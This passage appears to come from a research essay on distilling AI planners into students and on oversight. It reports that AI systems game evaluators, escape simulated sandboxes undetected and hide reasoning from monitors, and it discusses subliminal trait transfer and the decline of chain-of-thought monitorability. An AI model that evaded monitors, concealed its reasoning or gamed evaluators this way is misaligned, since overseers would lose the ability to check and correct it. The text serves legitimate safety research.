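Another worry is that small losses in accuracy add up. In the toy experiments, the model was always less accurate than the team it imitated. Suppose, for illustration, that each distilled answer adds a 1% chance of error. An answer for 32 shuffles depends on two answers for 16, four for 8 and so on, which makes 31 steps including the last, so it would be right only 0.99³¹ ≈ 73% of the time. A team can limit such losses by checking its work. When the program looked for a route through a graph, it tested whether each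 proposed point was adjacent to the last, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an answer serves the right aim.

Evidence from language agents also suggests that a student can lose a restraint its teacher had. After training on household tasks, Kong and colleagues' student often no longer waited for customers' answers before making tool calls, although its teacher usually waited. This looks more like a misplaced habit than a new goal, but an overseer who checked only the teacher would still have missed it.

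### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also copy traits that the overseer never sees in the data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
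4. A student trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
5. The experimenters ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names cats, although it was trained only on numbers. A developer who deletes every objectionable action from a planner's records therefore can't be sure that a student trained on the rest won't pick up the planner's other traits.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument takes $\theta_0$ as those weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ as the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. For small changes, the teacher's output on any input differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$,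 where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta^\top \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

If the student and teacher start from the same weights, the overlap between their changes can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's change or, at worst, at right angles to it, even when the input is unrelated to the trait. This isn't guaranteed if their starting weights differ.

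Some experiments support this. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model was trained on numbers from an OLMo model that favoured cats. The Qwen model then named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examines more closely which shared properties matter. It mainly uses Pythia, a family of small models that includes versions with the same starting weights but a different order of training data, and versions with different starting weights but the same order. The table shows how many students favoured the target animal more than every control student did. The last column gives those students' typical rise in the probability of naming the animal.

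| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither, but same size and design | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can pass between models that don't share a base model, but the effect is much weaker. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports transfer between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

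Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student trained with Qwen's standard instructions named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the original model. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so the effect can occur without LoRA.

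On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, passed on preferences too. It needed fewer training steps than training on the teacher's numbers, and a few hundred different texts gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer depends on a few tokens where teachers with different traits would write different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the transfer. This may offer a partial defence, but a developer can find the tokens only by knowing which traits to compare.

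The experiments tested a harmless trait, favourite animals, and the teachers were ordinary language models without planners. But a planner for a language agent often runs on the same base model as its student, and iterated amplification always trains a model on the work of its own copies. Tang and colleagues found the strongest transfer under these conditions.

### How evaluator errors become habits

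A planner's aims are only as good as the evaluator that scores its options. Suppose the evaluator's estimate for action $a$ is the true value plus an error:

$$\hat V(a) = V(a) + \varepsilon(a)$$

The planner picks the action with the highest estimate, which favours actions with a large positive error. A wider search therefore finds larger overestimates as well as better actions. If ten actions are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the planner will overrate its choice by 0.15 on average. With a hundred actions, the average is 0.25.

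Random errors do limited damage to a student because they favour different actions in different records, but consistent errors are more serious. Suppose the evaluator gives a high score to any page with the words "request received". The planner then handles duplicate orders by sending a contact form, which produces such a page but doesn't cancel anything. Contact forms appear in many of the training records, so the student learns to send them. If the developer later corrects the evaluator, the planner's choices change at once, but the student doesn't use an evaluator and keeps sending forms until somebody notices and retrains it.

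Christiano and colleagues warn of the same problem on a larger scale. An agent that maximises users' reported satisfaction might maintain false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. To avoid such crude measures, they split an evaluation into parts that a person can judge. But their loop also lacks the correction that AlphaGo Zero got from the results of finished games.

Chess offers a fairly direct example of a student inheriting an evaluation problem. The student trained by Ruoss and colleagues sometimes failed to win from a winning position because Stockfish's labels did not distinguish quick checkmates from slow ones. The evidence for language agents is indirect. Wei and colleagues describe how search can exploit an evaluator's mistakes, and students can learn to repeat a planner's actions, but the agent experiments in the earlier sections did not trace a known evaluator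 error from the planner into its student.

### Trees, traces and actions

An overseer who wants to catch such an error has more to work with before distillation than after it.

| Record | What an overseer can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Search tree | The options, the trials each received and their values | Why the evaluator gave those values, and any options that never entered the tree |
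| Reasoning trace | The facts, plans and reasons in the text | Any computation that the model did not write down |
| Action alone | What the agent did and what happened next | The alternatives and the reasons |

In the duplicate-order example, the tree shows that the planner used 3 of its 20 trials on messaging the seller, with a mean value of 0.20. An overseer can see that an irreversible action was among the candidates and block it in advance. The program computes its choice from these numbers, so the tree is an accurate record of how the planner chose among the options. A reasoning trace is not guaranteed to be accurate in this way, since a model can write its rationale after settling on an answer.

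But the values may come from a network that nobody can interpret. The 0.9 for opening the help article is a model's output with no reason given. An overseer with the complete search tree from one of KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack would probably have found thousands of reassuring values, all based on the same mistaken network. Trees of that size are also far too large to read by hand.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes testing written reasoning for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A trace can pass both tests and still misrepresent how the model reached its decision, and checking for this requires a separate test. Even so, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better with the reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer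 reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

If training shortens a student's reasoning, as it did for Kopiczko and colleagues' student, the reasoning probably gives a monitor less information. If a student writes no reasoning, an overseer can only watch its actions or try to find plans in its internal activations, as researchers have done for chess and Sokoban networks.

### Frontier models and visible reasoning

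Across large models generally, written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

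One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning on hard problems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

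AISI also tested monitors that see only a model's actions. It told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

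In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked for the causes. They found that the ability to reason without writing improves as a base model's perplexity falls. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

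A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Developers work to lower this number because doing so generally makes models more capable, so the loss of visible reasoning may be a side effect of ordinary progress. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which repeats its layers.

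Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what appears in their reasoning. Planner records are one kind of model-generated data, but these results concern the training of large models in general and are not evidence that distilling search has caused this increase in control.

Further training may be able to reverse part of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models that had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to compress its reasoning, and monitorability improved in all three. A developer who has shortened a student's reasoning could try the same stage. However, a trace that only stated the next action would also be informative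 about that action, so the reward alone doesn't ensure that the student records which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them.
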